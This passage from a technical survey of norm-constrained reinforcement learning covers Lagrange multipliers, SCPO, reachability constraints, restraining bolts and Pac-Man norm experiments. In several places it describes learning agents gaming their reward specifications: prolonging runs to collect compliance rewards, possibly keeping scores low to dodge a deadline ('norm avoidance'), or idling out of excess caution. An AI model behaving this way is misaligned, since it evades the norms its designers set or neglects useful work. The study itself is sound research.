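The constant λd does not affect the agent's choice, so λ acts as an ordinary penalty per violation. After each round of training, the program measures the violations and updates

λ ← max(0, λ + η(N − d)),

where η sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty rises while violations exceed the budget and falls while they stay below it. Zeitler, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints*, cite a result by Tessler and colleagues that one algorithm of this family, RCPO, almost surely converges to a policy that satisfies its constraints, under mild assumptions.

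### Why the multiplier oscillates

In the two-route example at γ = 0.9, the agent prefers the forbidden route as long as λ is below 1.71. Let the budget be 0.1, or one visit to f in ten runs, and let η be 0.5. An agent that adapts perfectly after each update behaves as follows:

| Round | λ | Route | Change to λ after each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0 rising to 1.35 | Forbidden | +0.45 |
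| 5 and 6 | 1.80, 1.75 | Clean | −0.05 |
| 7 | 1.70 | Forbidden | +0.45 |
| 8 to 16 | 2.15 falling to 1.75 | Clean | −0.05 |
| 17 | 1.70 | Forbidden | +0.45 |

From round 7 on, the agent violates the norm in one round out of ten, so it meets the budget on average. But no single round's policy enters f on 10% of runs. If training stops after round 17, the designer deploys an agent that enters f every time. A smaller η would keep λ closer to 1.71 but wouldn't end the alternation, because a fixed penalty of 1.71 only makes the agent indifferent between entering f and avoiding it. A program could instead save the policies from a whole cycle and pick one at random for each run.

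Real agents take time to adapt, which widens the swings. Suppose the agent needs five more rounds to change its behavior after λ first passes 1.71. By then λ has reached 4.05 and takes 47 clean rounds to fall back below the threshold. In a task where every useful policy carries some risk, the agent would be much too cautious throughout.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), which concerns language models, keeps the multiplier fixed and penalizes only violations above the budget. The objective becomes J(π) − λ × max(0, N(π) − d). With any λ above 1.71, the optimal policy in the two-route example enters f on exactly 10% of runs, for a return of 7.46. The paper proves that if returns lie between 0 and R_max and λ is at least R_max/ε, the optimal policy exceeds the budget by at most ε. With returns up to 10 and a tolerance of 0.01, this guarantee requires a λ of at least 1,000. Training still requires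 an estimate of the average number of violations, because a single run does not show whether the policy is over budget.

### Violations during training and after it

A multiplier that starts at 0 offers no protection until the agent has committed violations. In the example, the agent spends four rounds in f before λ is high enough, and for a physical robot each of those rounds would mean collisions. A higher starting value helps, but the designer has to guess it, just as with a constant penalty.

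Even after training, the budget permits violations. Many researchers use a budget of 25 in Safety Gym, where a standard run has 1,000 steps. A robot could meet it by spending 25 steps of every run in a hazard, or 250 steps of one run in ten. In the version where a collision ends the run, a robot can collide at most once, so the same budget would permit a collision in every run.

A budget of zero leaves no such room, because violations can average zero only if there are none. The multiplier then never falls, and it keeps rising if some violations are unavoidable. For the drone in the wind, λ would eventually outweigh the value of the delivery.

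Agents that keep some randomness in their actions have the same difficulty even in calm air. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves that, for agents that earn a bonus for varied behaviour, a large enough penalty brings the risk below any chosen positive level. With a budget of zero, such an agent could drive λ up indefinitely, so a small positive budget would be more sensible.

### Limits on the worst moment

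*State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that many safety rules should hold at every moment, not on average over a run. A robot holding a glass, for example, should let go only when the glass rests on a stable surface. A separate constraint for every step would take too much computation, so the paper's algorithm, SCPO, limits the expected maximum cost in a run.

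The program stores with each state the highest cost so far, M, and counts only the amount by which a new cost exceeds M. If five steps have costs of 0, 2, 1, 5 and 0, the increments are 0, 2, 0, 3 and 0. They add up to 5, the highest cost, whereas an ordinary total would be 8. Because this expresses the maximum as a sum, existing methods for sums can handle it.

For norms that an agent either breaks or keeps, with costs of 1 and 0, the expected maximum cost in a run is the probability of at least one violation. Suppose one agent visits a forbidden state once in every run, and another visits it ten times in one run out of ten and never in the rest. Both average one visit per run, but the expected maximum is 1 for the first agent and 0.1 for the second. The drawback, as with a single penalty per run, is that violations after the first add nothing.

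At each update, SCPO allows only a small change to the policy and requires the predicted worst cost, plus a safety margin, to stay within the limit. The margin grows with the length of the run and the size of the change. If SCPO solved each update exactly, the expected worst cost would stay within the limit throughout training. In practice it approximates the solution, and when it finds no allowed update, it reduces the cost and ignores the reward.

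Zhao and colleagues tested SCPO on 14 combinations of simulated robots and hazards, comparing it with plain TRPO and seven methods designed for safety, with every cost limit set to 0. They report that SCPO kept costs near zero without losing reward in tests with simple robots, a four-legged robot and a two-legged walker. The other methods' costs did not get close to zero. In one test, the true expected worst cost during training lay between 0.01 and 0.05, and the algorithm's upper bound was off by about 0.001. On a humanoid robot, SCPO had the lowest cost per step but a higher cost per run than several rivals, because it took longer paths around the hazards.

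Zhao and colleagues attribute the rival algorithms' failure to their use of cumulative costs. But with a limit of exactly 0 and no negative costs, a cumulative constraint and a limit on the maximum permit the same policies. SCPO's advantage must then come from how easily it finds such a policy, and its safety margin may matter as much as its definition of cost. Still, two research groups found that CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian do not reach zero violations with a budget of zero, which is a good reason not to rely on the budget alone. SCPO's guarantee also covers only the expected value, and Zhao and colleagues accept that violations can still happen after deployment.

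### Constraints on where the agent can still go

A reachability constraint looks ahead. Instead of adding up future costs, the program estimates the worst cost the agent will meet if it does its best to avoid trouble from now on. In a deterministic environment this is

W(s) = max(cost of s, the lowest W among the states the agent can move to next).

In the one-way street that ends at private property, W is 1 at the last position because every action there is a violation. W is also 1 at every earlier position in the street, because each leads only to the last one. At the junction, W is 0 because the car can take another road. Turning into the street would raise W from 0 to 1, so the constraint prohibits the turn however long the street is.

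Zeitler and colleagues describe a 2022 method by Yu and colleagues that uses this idea. It requires the agent never to commit a violation, but only from states where it can still avoid one, and enforces this with a form of Lagrange multiplier. In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gong and colleagues extend the approach to environments with randomness and aim to keep agents from becoming so cautious that they neglect the task.

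Like any strict rule, a reachability constraint permits a policy with no violations however low its reward, so a car trained under it could still stay in its garage.

Zeitler and colleagues also argue that it is hard to find a cost budget that guarantees the agent never visits an unsafe state. As an alternative, they cite a theorem by Miller and colleagues. If some policy is certain to stay within the permitted states, there is a modified reward function for which an ordinary optimal policy also stays there and earns as much as any such policy can. A designer who can construct this reward function therefore doesn't need a special learning algorithm to strictly prohibit states.

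### What the designer still has to supply

| Method | What the designer provides | What the agent has to experience |
|---|---|---|
| Learned Minmax penalty | Labels for unsafe states, and runs that end there | Some reward, and visits to unsafe states |
| Lagrange multiplier | A cost for each violation and a budget | Enough violations to estimate their average |
| SCPO | A cost for each violation and a limit on the worst one | Enough violations to predict the worst cost |
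| Reachability constraint | Labels or costs for forbidden states | Enough failures to learn which states lead to them |

Every method relies on the labels. If the designer labels the private property but not illegal reversing, the car will learn to drive to the end of the one-way street and reverse out. Labelling conflicted states may require a program that works out which norms apply to each action.

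Rare violations are hard to budget for. Suppose the budget is one collision in 10,000 trips and the program updates λ after each batch of 100 trips. Most batches contain no collision, and each of these lowers λ by 0.0001η. A batch with one collision has a rate 100 times the budget and raises λ by 0.0099η. The penalty therefore depends mostly on how recently the last collision happened.

Training on recorded data can spare the agent some of these failures. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* trains agents from a fixed data set under a cost budget, so the agent commits no new violations while it learns. The method adjusts the policy to maximise the combined objective and the multiplier to minimise it. The paper reports that this reliably enforced the constraints on DSRL, a standard benchmark. Someone still had to collect the data, and an agent can learn little about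 dangers missing from them.

An agent also needs experience of success. In *RLVP* (2026), training on a penalty alone, with no reward for the outcome, reduced task success to zero in every run, because an agent can avoid all penalties by doing nothing useful. Adding the penalty to the outcome reward did not reliably produce agents that were both successful and compliant. Agents consistently completed the task with almost no violations only when training also rewarded them for fulfilling requirements, started them off with demonstrations of compliant behaviour, and used annealing, a gradual adjustment during training.

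## Norms that conflict and norms that extend over time

When every available action breaks a norm, an agent that maximises return takes the action that reduces its return least, so only that smallest reduction deters it from getting into the situation. With deadlines, and with duties that arise only once the agent has broken another norm, the agent's present state may not show whether it has violated a norm. Researchers solve this by adding a small memory to the state. The designer also has to set the penalties so that the agent breaks the less important norm when it must break one. In published work, designers set the penalties by hand, calculate them from a ranking of the norms, or try many combinations.

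### The price of a conflicted state

Suppose that every action in a conflicted state breaks either norm A, with a penalty of 3, or norm B, with a penalty of 8. The agent breaks A, so the state costs it 3. Raising B's penalty to 800 would not make the agent any keener to stay out, because it never pays that penalty. In general, if action a incurs penalties of P(a) and leads to a task return of R(a), the state is worth

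the highest value of R(a) − P(a) among the available actions.

The task reward can therefore reverse the designer's order of importance. If breaking B also earned a reward of 6, the agent would lose only 2 on balance by breaking it, and would break B instead of A. To preserve that order, the difference between the two penalties has to exceed the difference in task reward.

A designer can strengthen the deterrent by adding a separate penalty for being in the state. A penalty of 5, added once to the penalty for whichever violation follows, raises the total from 3 to 8. It applies to every action in the state, so it does not affect which norm the agent breaks.

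The extra penalty also applies when the agent is not to blame for the conflict. Suppose a cleaning robot receives a reward of 1 for a round of cleaning and has a 10% chance of meeting an unavoidable conflict, such as broken glass. If each conflict carries a penalty of 3, the expected reward for the round is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. An extra penalty of 5 lowers it to 0.2, and an extra penalty of 10 lowers it to −0.3, so the robot stays in its dock. The extra penalty has to be large enough to discourage careless routes but small enough to keep useful work worthwhile.

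### How the cost reaches earlier decisions

The last chance to avoid a conflicted state may come many steps before it, as with the taxi that turns into a one-way street. Suppose the taxi gets a reward of 1 for turning in and loses 3 when it meets the conflict k steps later. It stays out only if 3γᵏ is greater than 1. This holds for streets of up to 10 steps at γ = 0.9, up to 109 at γ = 0.99, and only one at γ = 0.5. Adding the penalty of 5 extends the limit at γ = 0.9 from 10 steps to 19. Doubling the total loss adds only six or seven steps at this γ, because discounting shrinks the loss by the same proportion at every step.

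A learning agent also needs time to discover the penalty. In Q-learning, each trip carries an estimate back by one step, so the taxi has to drive down a ten-step street more than ten times before its estimate at the junction changes. Q-learning also passes back only the estimate for the best action, so if untried actions start at 0, the conflicted state looks harmless until the agent has tried every action in it.

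### Deadlines and duties that follow a violation

*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of obligation by their timing. A punctual obligation applies at a single moment, such as stopping at a red light. A maintenance obligation requires the agent to keep something true until a deadline, such as leaving the headlights on until sunrise. An achievement obligation requires the agent to do something at least once before a deadline. The paper's example is the travelling merchant, who now must reach the market before sunset once he has left home.

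A contrary-to-duty obligation arises only when the agent has violated another norm, and usually limits the damage. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), an article by two of the same researchers, gives the example of a car that should keep 10 metres from the vehicles in front and behind. If the vehicle behind comes closer than that, the car should slow down to leave more room in front.

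Suppose a merchant must never enter a dangerous area, and must hand over his goods if bandits attack him there. Combining these two norms into one rule that he either satisfies or breaks does not work. If he never enters, he satisfies both norms, so the combined rule amounts to "never enter". Once he enters, he has broken the rule and gains nothing by handing over the goods. The program therefore needs a separate penalty for each norm.

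Deadlines cause a problem that separate penalties do not solve. Two merchants may stand on the same square at sunset when only one of them has been to the market. In a Markov decision process, reward depends only on the current state and action, so if the state records only position and time, the program cannot penalise one merchant and spare the other.

### Giving the agent a memory

The missing information can come from an automaton, which is a short list of memory states with rules for moving between them. For the merchant's deadline, two memory states are enough:

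- "Idle" means that no deadline applies. It changes to "pending" when the merchant is at home.
- "Pending" means that the merchant still has to reach the market. It changes to "idle" at the market. If the sun sets first, the program registers a violation, subtracts the penalty and returns to "idle".

The two merchants' journeys then look like this:

| Step | First merchant | Memory | Second merchant | Memory |
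|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At home | Pending | At home | Pending |
| 2 | At the market | Idle | In the forest | Pending |
| 3 | On the road | Idle | On the road | Pending |
| 4 | On the road at sunset | Idle | On the road at sunset | Violation, then idle |

The program treats position, time and memory together as the agent's state. In this enlarged environment, often called a product MDP, the reward again depends only on the present, so ordinary Q-learning works. The agent can learn that being far from the market late in the day leads to a penalty when the memory is "pending" and is harmless when it is "idle". With a penalty of 50 for missing the deadline, Neufeld and colleagues' merchant took a shorter, less profitable route and reached the market in time.

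A designer does not have to draw the automaton by hand. Neufeld and colleagues write the violation as a formula in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events, and existing algorithms translate it. The formula for the deadline is

◇(home ∧ (¬market U sunset)).

Here ◇ means "at some point", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and U means "until". The formula is true if at some point the merchant is at home and then does not visit the market until the sun sets.

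Returning to "idle" after a violation matters when a norm can be broken more than once. Otherwise, the automaton would stay in its "violated" state, and the merchant would incur the same penalty whether or not he committed a second violation. Neufeld and colleagues note that he would then have walked into a second dangerous area that he could have avoided. For maintenance obligations, the automaton instead returns to its memory state from just before the violation, so the agent incurs the penalty again on each step until it complies or the deadline passes.

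### Weighing one violation against another

Kasenberg and Scheutz's vacuum-cleaning robot uses penalties to settle conflicts between norms. Each norm has a weight and its own automaton. At every step, the robot chooses an ordinary action and decides whether to suspend each norm. Suspending a norm freezes its automaton for that step and incurs a penalty equal to the norm's weight. The robot looks for the policy with the lowest expected discounted penalty, among those that let it go on satisfying its norms whenever it does not suspend them.

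The four norms were to keep the rooms clean (weight 1), not to talk to people who are speaking (5), not to suffer damage (200) and not to let people come to harm (40,000). With γ = 0.99, the robot settled three conflicts as follows:

| Situation | Cost of the chosen action | Cost of an alternative |
|---|---|---|
| A puddle that would damage the robot but dries up in three steps | Wait: 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97 | Vacuum it up: 200 |
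| Broken glass, with a 1 in 8 chance per step that someone walks in | Vacuum it up: 200 | Leave it for one step: 1 + 40,000/8 = 5,001 |
| Broken glass, when the robot can warn someone who may be on the phone | Warn the person and leave the glass: 103.96 | Vacuum it up: 200 |

The last case depends on the discount factor. The 103.96 consists of just under 4 for the expected penalty of interrupting the call and 100 for leaving the room dirty forever, which is 1/(1 − 0.99). At γ = 0.999 the penalty for the dirty room would be 1,000, so the robot would vacuum up the glass and damage itself. Its decision switches at a γ of about 0.995. A designer who had chosen the weights carefully could still reverse this decision by changing γ slightly.

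Kasenberg and Scheutz use discounting to keep the total cost finite, but they concede that it is debatable whether future wrongs should count for less. Of the two alternatives they consider, planning over a fixed number of steps would be similarly short-sighted, and minimising the average cost per step would give temporary violations no weight.

Their method also requires the robot to know all the transition probabilities in advance, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of norms. Each norm multiplies the number of states by the size of its automaton and doubles the number of actions, since the robot can keep or suspend the norm. Ten norms with two-state automata would multiply both the states and the actions by 1,024, giving about a million times as many state-action pairs.

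### Why rewarding compliance makes agents procrastinate

A "restraining bolt" adds automata to an agent that learns by trial and error without knowing the transition probabilities. De Giacomo and colleagues introduced it in 2019 for safety rules. Their version gives the agent an extra reward whenever its behaviour satisfies a rule.

Rewarding an agent for satisfying a norm goes wrong when the norm applies only under some condition. In logic, "if there are pedestrians at the crossing, stop" is true whenever there are no pedestrians. According to AIhub, an agent rewarded for satisfying this rule therefore also earns the reward on every step when nobody is near the crossing. It can then collect more reward by prolonging its run than by reaching its destination.

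Neufeld and colleagues work through a case in which no size of reward gives the right behaviour. A merchant earns 50 for each resource he extracts and 100 for each one he delivers to the market. A norm prohibits taking wood from trees, and he earns r on every step on which he does not break it. He starts in a dangerous area, where he can fight his way out or make useless attempts to escape until the run ends. Three of his options are:

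| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| Take only ore and deliver it | 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) |
| Take ore and wood and deliver both | 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴ |
| Stay in the dangerous area for 15 steps, then lose 50 | r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵ |

At γ = 0.9, the merchant leaves the wood alone only if r is above 103.14 and exits the dangerous area only if r is below 59.99, so no value of r satisfies both. At γ = 0.8, any r between about 76 and 123 would work. Neufeld and colleagues reply that a designer may not be free to change γ because it has already been tuned for the main task.

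Their solution, the normative restraining bolt, penalises violations and gives no reward for compliance. If the merchant loses p for taking wood, p must still exceed 103.14 but no longer has an upper limit. Delivering only the ore is worth 75.4, whatever the penalty, and staying in the dangerous area is worth −10.3.

The two schemes differ by a constant added to every step. Giving r for each compliant step is the same as giving r on every step and subtracting it when the agent breaks the norm. The subtraction is an ordinary penalty. The constant r rewards the agent for making the run last longer, as it did in the two-route example.

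The same mechanism can represent permissions. Suppose a norm prohibits the merchant from taking wood, with an exception when he is carrying none. The program subtracts 100 from the reward each time he takes wood and adds 100 back if the exception applies. In the experiment, the merchant took wood once and then stopped.

### When the agent has already broken a norm

Normative restraining bolts handle contrary-to-duty obligations by giving each norm its own penalty. In one experiment, the merchant received a penalty of 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to hand over his goods when attacked there. He could not avoid the first area, so he entered it and handed over the goods. He went round the second, although crossing it would have brought him more resources.

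The second penalty also adds to the deterrent against entering. Once inside, the merchant loses 120 or the value of the goods he hands over, whichever is less. A merchant with few goods has little to lose beyond the penalty of 5, and one whose goods are worth more than 120 would fight and accept the penalty of 120.

Violation counting is an alternative that needs no separate penalties. It improves on a scheme in which the program applies the same fixed penalty to any action that breaks at least one norm. Under that scheme, a merchant in a dangerous area receives the same penalty whether he fights or hands over his goods, because being there is already a violation. He therefore fights, which is more profitable. With violation counting, the program records that fighting breaks two norms and handing over the goods breaks one. It first keeps the actions with the lowest expected total of future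 penalties, then picks those that break the fewest norms at that moment, and uses task reward only to choose among the remaining actions.

In an experiment on the merchant's map, this was enough to make the merchant hand over the goods. On a map with four dangerous areas, he could either enter the second area or go around it and then be forced through two more. He entered it, which resulted in fewer violations overall.

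Counting treats all norms as equally serious. In the earlier example, norms A and B would each count as one violation, so the agent would have no reason to prefer breaking one over the other, although the designer considered B almost three times as bad. The future total also counts the steps that contain a violation, not the norms broken on each step. Discounting aside, an agent would therefore break three norms on one step rather than one norm on each of two steps.

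### Deriving penalties from a ranking

Setting penalties by trial and error is harder when norms conflict. A designer may know that the deadline matters more than avoiding danger without knowing which numbers will produce that behaviour. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), calculate the numbers from the designer's ranking of the norms. They use multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), in which the agent keeps a separate estimate of future reward for each objective. The task is one objective, and each norm is another.

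The calculation has three stages:

1. An algorithm called convex hull value iteration finds every policy that would be optimal for some set of penalties, and records its expected violations of each norm and its task return.
2. The program picks the policy that the ranking favours. It keeps those with the fewest discounted violations of the most important norm, then among these the ones with the fewest violations of the next norm, and so on, with the task last.
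3. A linear program, a standard method for optimising a sum under constraints, finds the smallest total of penalties at which the chosen policy beats every other by a small margin.

An agent that learns the optimal policy for these penalties will respect the ranking. Neufeld and colleagues also prove that if the norms never conflict, a policy exists that minimises the discounted number of violations of every norm at once.

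In the main example, the merchant's most important norm is to reach the market before sunset, and the next is to stay out of dangerous areas. As before, he has to cross one such area to get there. With only the norm against entering dangerous areas, he circles near his home until the run ends. With both norms ranked in this order, he crosses the first area, goes around the second and arrives in time.

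The derived penalties are 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, so the more important norm has the smaller penalty. A simplified version without discounting suggests why. In this version, the merchant earns nothing if he stays at home, 50 if he crosses one dangerous area and 100 if he crosses two. To keep him out of the second area, the penalty for entering each area has to exceed 50, say 51. Crossing the first area then earns him 50 and incurs a penalty of 51, for a net loss of 1. A deadline penalty of just over 1 is enough to make him go, because the market's reward offsets the rest of the danger penalty. So the size of a penalty doesn't show how important the designer considers a norm.

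For the merchant who must hand over his goods when attacked, the calculation gives minimum penalties of 2.9 for entering danger and 67.7 for keeping the goods. A year earlier, Neufeld and colleagues had set these penalties by hand at 5 and 120, about 1.7 and 1.8 times the minimum.

Because each norm has its own estimate, a designer can switch a norm off by setting its penalty to zero. In one test, a permission to take some wood came into force only after 15 steps. The merchant passed the first tree, took wood from the second, and then obeyed the prohibition again. Such a change may require solving the linear program again, but not repeating the much slower search for policies.

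That search is the main obstacle, because the number of policies it has to consider can grow exponentially with the number of states, and the automata have already multiplied the states. For the merchant's small map and two norms, the search took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory.

### Giving up the strict ranking

In their 2026 paper, Neufeld and colleagues apply normative restraining bolts to deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to handle environments too large for a table of estimates. Penalties cannot be calculated exactly in such environments. They also give up the strict ranking, because under it a more important norm can never be traded for anything else, so the self-driving car described earlier would stay in its garage.

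Instead, the program tries many combinations of penalties, trains agents with each one and keeps the combination whose agents behave best. The designer defines "best" with a formula:

average task score / highest possible score + the sum over all norms of bʷ × the share of possible violations avoided.

The number w is the norm's rank. More important norms have higher ranks, and two norms can share a rank. As the number b grows, the formula approaches a strict ranking, and at b = 1 all norms and the task count equally.

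Neufeld and colleagues used b = 10. With two ranks, this gives the more important norm a weight of 100, the other norm 10 and the task 1, so the task still has very little influence. Avoiding one more percentage point of the possible violations of the top norm is worth as much as avoiding ten more percentage points for the lower norm, or raising the task score from zero to its maximum.

For a car with a single norm, however, b = 10 could be far too lenient. If parking scores 0 on the task and a completed trip scores 1, with at most one collision per trip, driving scores higher than parking at any collision risk below 10%. To require fewer than one collision in 10,000 trips, the designer would have to set b to 10,000. So relaxing the ranking lets the car drive, but someone still has to decide how much collision risk a trip is worth.

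### Conflicting norms in Pac-Man

The experiments use the larger of the two Pac-Man mazes described earlier. It measures 5 by 18 squares and contains 55 food pellets and two power pellets. The ghosts wander randomly, and a power pellet frightens them for a while. The agent earns 10 points for each food pellet, 200 for each frightened ghost it eats and 500 for a win. It loses 1 point per step and 500 if a ghost catches it. The highest possible score is 1,795.

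Neufeld and colleagues combined four norms in different ways:

- The "vegan" norm prohibits eating ghosts.
- A permission allows the agent to eat the blue ghost but not the orange one.
- The "hungry" norm requires the agent to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100.
- The "penalty" norm requires the agent to stop for one turn after eating a ghost.

The vegan and hungry norms conflict, and the hungry norm takes priority. An ideal agent therefore eats exactly one ghost per game, early on.

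For each combination, the program tried 100 sets of penalties between 50 and 5,000. It evaluated each set by training five agents and running each agent for 1,000 games. Training a single agent could take 20 million steps and about five hours on one processor core, so the search for one combination could take around 2,500 core-hours.

With only the vegan norm, larger penalties reduced violations and the score until each levelled off. The search settled on a penalty of 1,637 per ghost, almost ten times the minimum of 168 estimated from the scores in the larger maze, so it finds penalties that work but not the smallest ones. When Neufeld and colleagues repeated the search on the merchant's map, the penalties differed from those calculated exactly but produced the same behaviour.

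They then trained 20 agents with each chosen set and ran each agent for 10,000 games. They used two standard algorithms. DQN estimates the value of each action, as Q-learning does, and PPO adjusts the policy directly. The main results for agents that received a list of features of the game, such as the positions of the ghosts, were:

| Norms | Algorithm | Games with a missed "hungry" deadline | Prohibited ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Average score |
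|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | PPO | 72.7% | 3.64 | 85% | 1,498 |
| Hungry | PPO | 5.6% | No prohibition | 83% | 1,441 |
| Hungry and vegan | PPO | 3.6% | 1.03 | 82% | 909 |
| Hungry and vegan | DQN | 40.6% | 0.09 | 18% | 44 |
| Hungry, vegan and penalty | PPO | 3.3% | 1.10 | 90% | 1,030 |
| Hungry and vegan, blue ghost allowed | DQN | 17.3% | 0.21 | 89% | 1,223 |

The first row shows how many violations an agent trained without norms would have committed. PPO came close to the ideal when the two norms conflicted. It ate more than one ghost in 5.6% of games, and in 1.6% it ate a ghost despite missing the deadline. It also learned the contrary-to-duty obligation to stop after eating a ghost, and failed to do so about three times per thousand games.

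DQN did badly on the same conflict, using penalties the search had chosen for PPO. Its agents missed the deadline in 40.6% of games and ate a ghost in at most 9.3%. So in at least half of the games, they neither ate a ghost nor reached 100 points. Ghosts may have caught them early, or they may have learned to keep their score below 100 so that the deadline never came. This second behavior would be close to what *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* calls norm avoidance.

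PPO made a different error when the vegan norm came with a permission to eat blue ghosts. It ate only 0.73 blue ghosts per game, compared with 1.82 without norms. Neufeld and colleagues think the chosen features made it hard for PPO to tell the ghosts apart. If so, the penalty for eating the orange ghost also deterred it from eating the blue one. DQN ate 1.90 blue ghosts per game and rarely touched the orange one.

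The case in the last row of the table is the best evidence for relaxing the ranking. When Neufeld and colleagues recalculated which of the penalties they had tried would be best at other values of b, a higher b slightly reduced missed deadlines but led to many more prohibited ghosts. However, the search was not fully reliable. Another set of penalties cut DQN's missed deadlines from 17.3% to 7.8% and its prohibited ghosts from 0.21 to 0.05 per game, and lowered the score by only about 3%.

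Neufeld and colleagues also compared their agents with two earlier methods, which correct an agent's decisions with the help of a planning program:

| Method | Ghosts eaten per game, vegan norm | Score | Prohibited ghosts per game, blue ghost allowed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraining bolts with PPO | 0.005 | 839 | 0.024 | 963 |
| Restraining bolts with DQN | 0.009 | 869 | 0.053 | 1,214 |
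| OFTEN-DEEPRL | 0.06 | 825 | 0.03 | 1,139 |
| Policy fixes | 0.19 | 793 | 0.05 | 900 |

The restraining bolts did clearly better on the vegan norm. With the permission, which method is better depends on how a designer weighs points against violations, since DQN scored higher than OFTEN-DEEPRL but ate more prohibited ghosts. The restraining bolts needed more training experience, while the other methods needed a simplified model of the game and took longer per training step. The comparison covers only these two sets of norms, which the developers of the earlier methods had already modelled.

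Delayed penalties remained the hardest part when the agents learned from images of the game. Under the vegan norm, where the penalty immediately follows the violation, DQN ate fewer than one ghost per thousand games. Under the hungry norm alone, it missed the deadline in 13.9% of games and won only 65%, although its best training run did much better. For the conflict between the hungry and vegan norms, training from images produced no good agents. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to the delay between passing up a ghost and being penalized for it at 100 points. During that delay, the agent is penalized only for eating ghosts.

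## Ranking norms and task instead of adding them up

Penalties put violations and task reward on one scale, so the designer has to decide how much a violation is worth. An agent can instead estimate the two separately and compare them in a fixed order. If the task comes first, the agent chooses a policy without violations whenever doing so loses no task reward, however large the rewards are. If the norms come first, it avoids violations however much task reward it loses. Neither order needs a penalty size, but small errors in the estimates can decide between actions that are actually equal. Ignoring small differences solves this, though the designer then has to choose how small they must be. With norms first, an agent may also do nothing when every useful action carries some risk of a violation, and it may deliberately bring about an exception to a norm.

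### Choosing an action by rank

Lexicographic selection works like alphabetical order, where the second letters of two words matter only if the first letters are the same. For each action, the agent separately estimates future task reward, Q_R, and future violations, Q_V. Each violation counts as −1, so the best possible Q_V is 0. When the norms rank first, the agent finds the actions with the highest Q_V, then picks the one with the highest Q_R among them.

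Alcaraz's *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* gives the example of a driverless taxi that has to pick up a customer in a city. The speed limit is 50 km/h, and the taxi may not stop on the road because there is a parking spot nearby.

| Action | Q_R | Q_V |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | −1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | −1 |

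With the norms first, the taxi rules out stopping and speeding, then drives at 50 km/h because that earns a reward of 60 rather than 40. With the task first, it stops on the road because that earns the highest reward, 100. If it added everything into one reward, the penalty for a violation would have to exceed 40, the difference between 100 and 60, to make it drive at 50 km/h. If all rewards were ten times as large, the penalty would have to exceed 400, but both rankings would give the same answers. Alcaraz prefers ranking because, if rewards have no upper limit, some reward may outweigh whatever penalty the designer chooses.

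In a small grid version of this task, an agent that ranked the norms first earned 77 of the 79 points available without a violation.

The two estimates also have to describe the same future behaviour. Alcaraz's update rule calculates Q_R as if the agent will take the most rewarding action at every later step, even one that the norms would rule out. Suppose that after a left turn the agent can earn 100 points by violating a norm or 10 points lawfully, and after a right turn it can earn 50 points lawfully. Q_V is 0 for both turns, because the agent can continue lawfully after either. Q_R is 100 for the left turn and 50 for the right, so the agent turns left, then avoids the violation and earns only 10. The program can prevent this by updating Q_R using only the actions that remain after it compares Q_V.

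### Norms first or task first

The two orders give these results in the two-route example:

| Situation | Task first | Norms first |
|---|---|---|
| Original, γ = 1 | Clean route | Clean route |
| Original, γ = 0.9 | Forbidden route | Clean route |
| Mirrored, γ = 0.9 | Clean route | Clean route |
| Clean route closed, but the agent can wait at the start | Forbidden route | Waits for ever |

If the task ranks first, the norm only breaks ties, which is enough when a permitted route returns as much as the forbidden one. At γ = 1 both routes return 10, so the agent follows the norm, and it would still do so if the goal were worth 10 million. But the agent never gives up task reward to comply. At γ = 0.9 the forbidden route returns more, so the agent enters f, and it would do so even if that route returned only a millionth of a point more.

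If norms rank above the task, the agent would choose a permitted route worth 0.01 over a forbidden one worth 10 million. This ranking suits norms that nobody would trade for task performance, but most norms are not like that.

### Why exact ties are fragile

Two actions tie only if their estimates are exactly equal. In the earlier Q-learning example, the estimates for two equally good routes were still far apart after four trips along each. An agent that ranked the task first would find no tie and so ignore the norm. With more experience the estimates move closer together, but the agent would still rank an action estimated at 9.999 above one estimated at 9.998.

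Ties in Q_V are more reliable when nothing is random. If all estimates start at 0, an action that never leads to a violation keeps an estimate of exactly 0. But suppose two actions each cause an immediate violation 10% of the time, and each update moves an estimate 5% of the way towards the latest result, the rate Alcaraz used for his taxi. Both estimates then keep fluctuating around −0.1, typically by about 0.05. One is almost always higher than the other, so the choice between them depends on chance, and task reward has no influence.

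The usual remedy is slack, which means keeping every action whose estimate is within some margin δ of the best. Alcaraz illustrates it with three actions:

| Action | Q_V | Q_R |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 |
| b | −1 | 20 |
| c | −0.2 | 15 |

Without slack, the agent chooses a. With a slack of 0.3 on violations, a and c both remain, and it chooses c because c has the higher reward. With a slack of 1, all three remain and it chooses b. In a taxi grid with a shortcut over the pavement, an agent with a slack of 1 took the shortcut and committed one violation, while the strict agent did neither.

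The slack needed on the task reward depends on the scale of the rewards, just as a penalty does. At γ = 0.9, an agent that ranks the task first takes the clean route only if the slack is at least 1.71, the same number a penalty had to exceed. If the goal were worth 100, the slack would have to be at least 17.1.

Alcaraz also suggests setting the slack as a percentage of the gap between the best and worst actions. This removes the dependence on scale but makes the agent's choice depend on options it would never take. At 10%, the slack on violations in the table is 0.1, and the agent chooses a. If a fourth action with ten expected violations became available, the slack would rise to 1 and the agent would switch to b.

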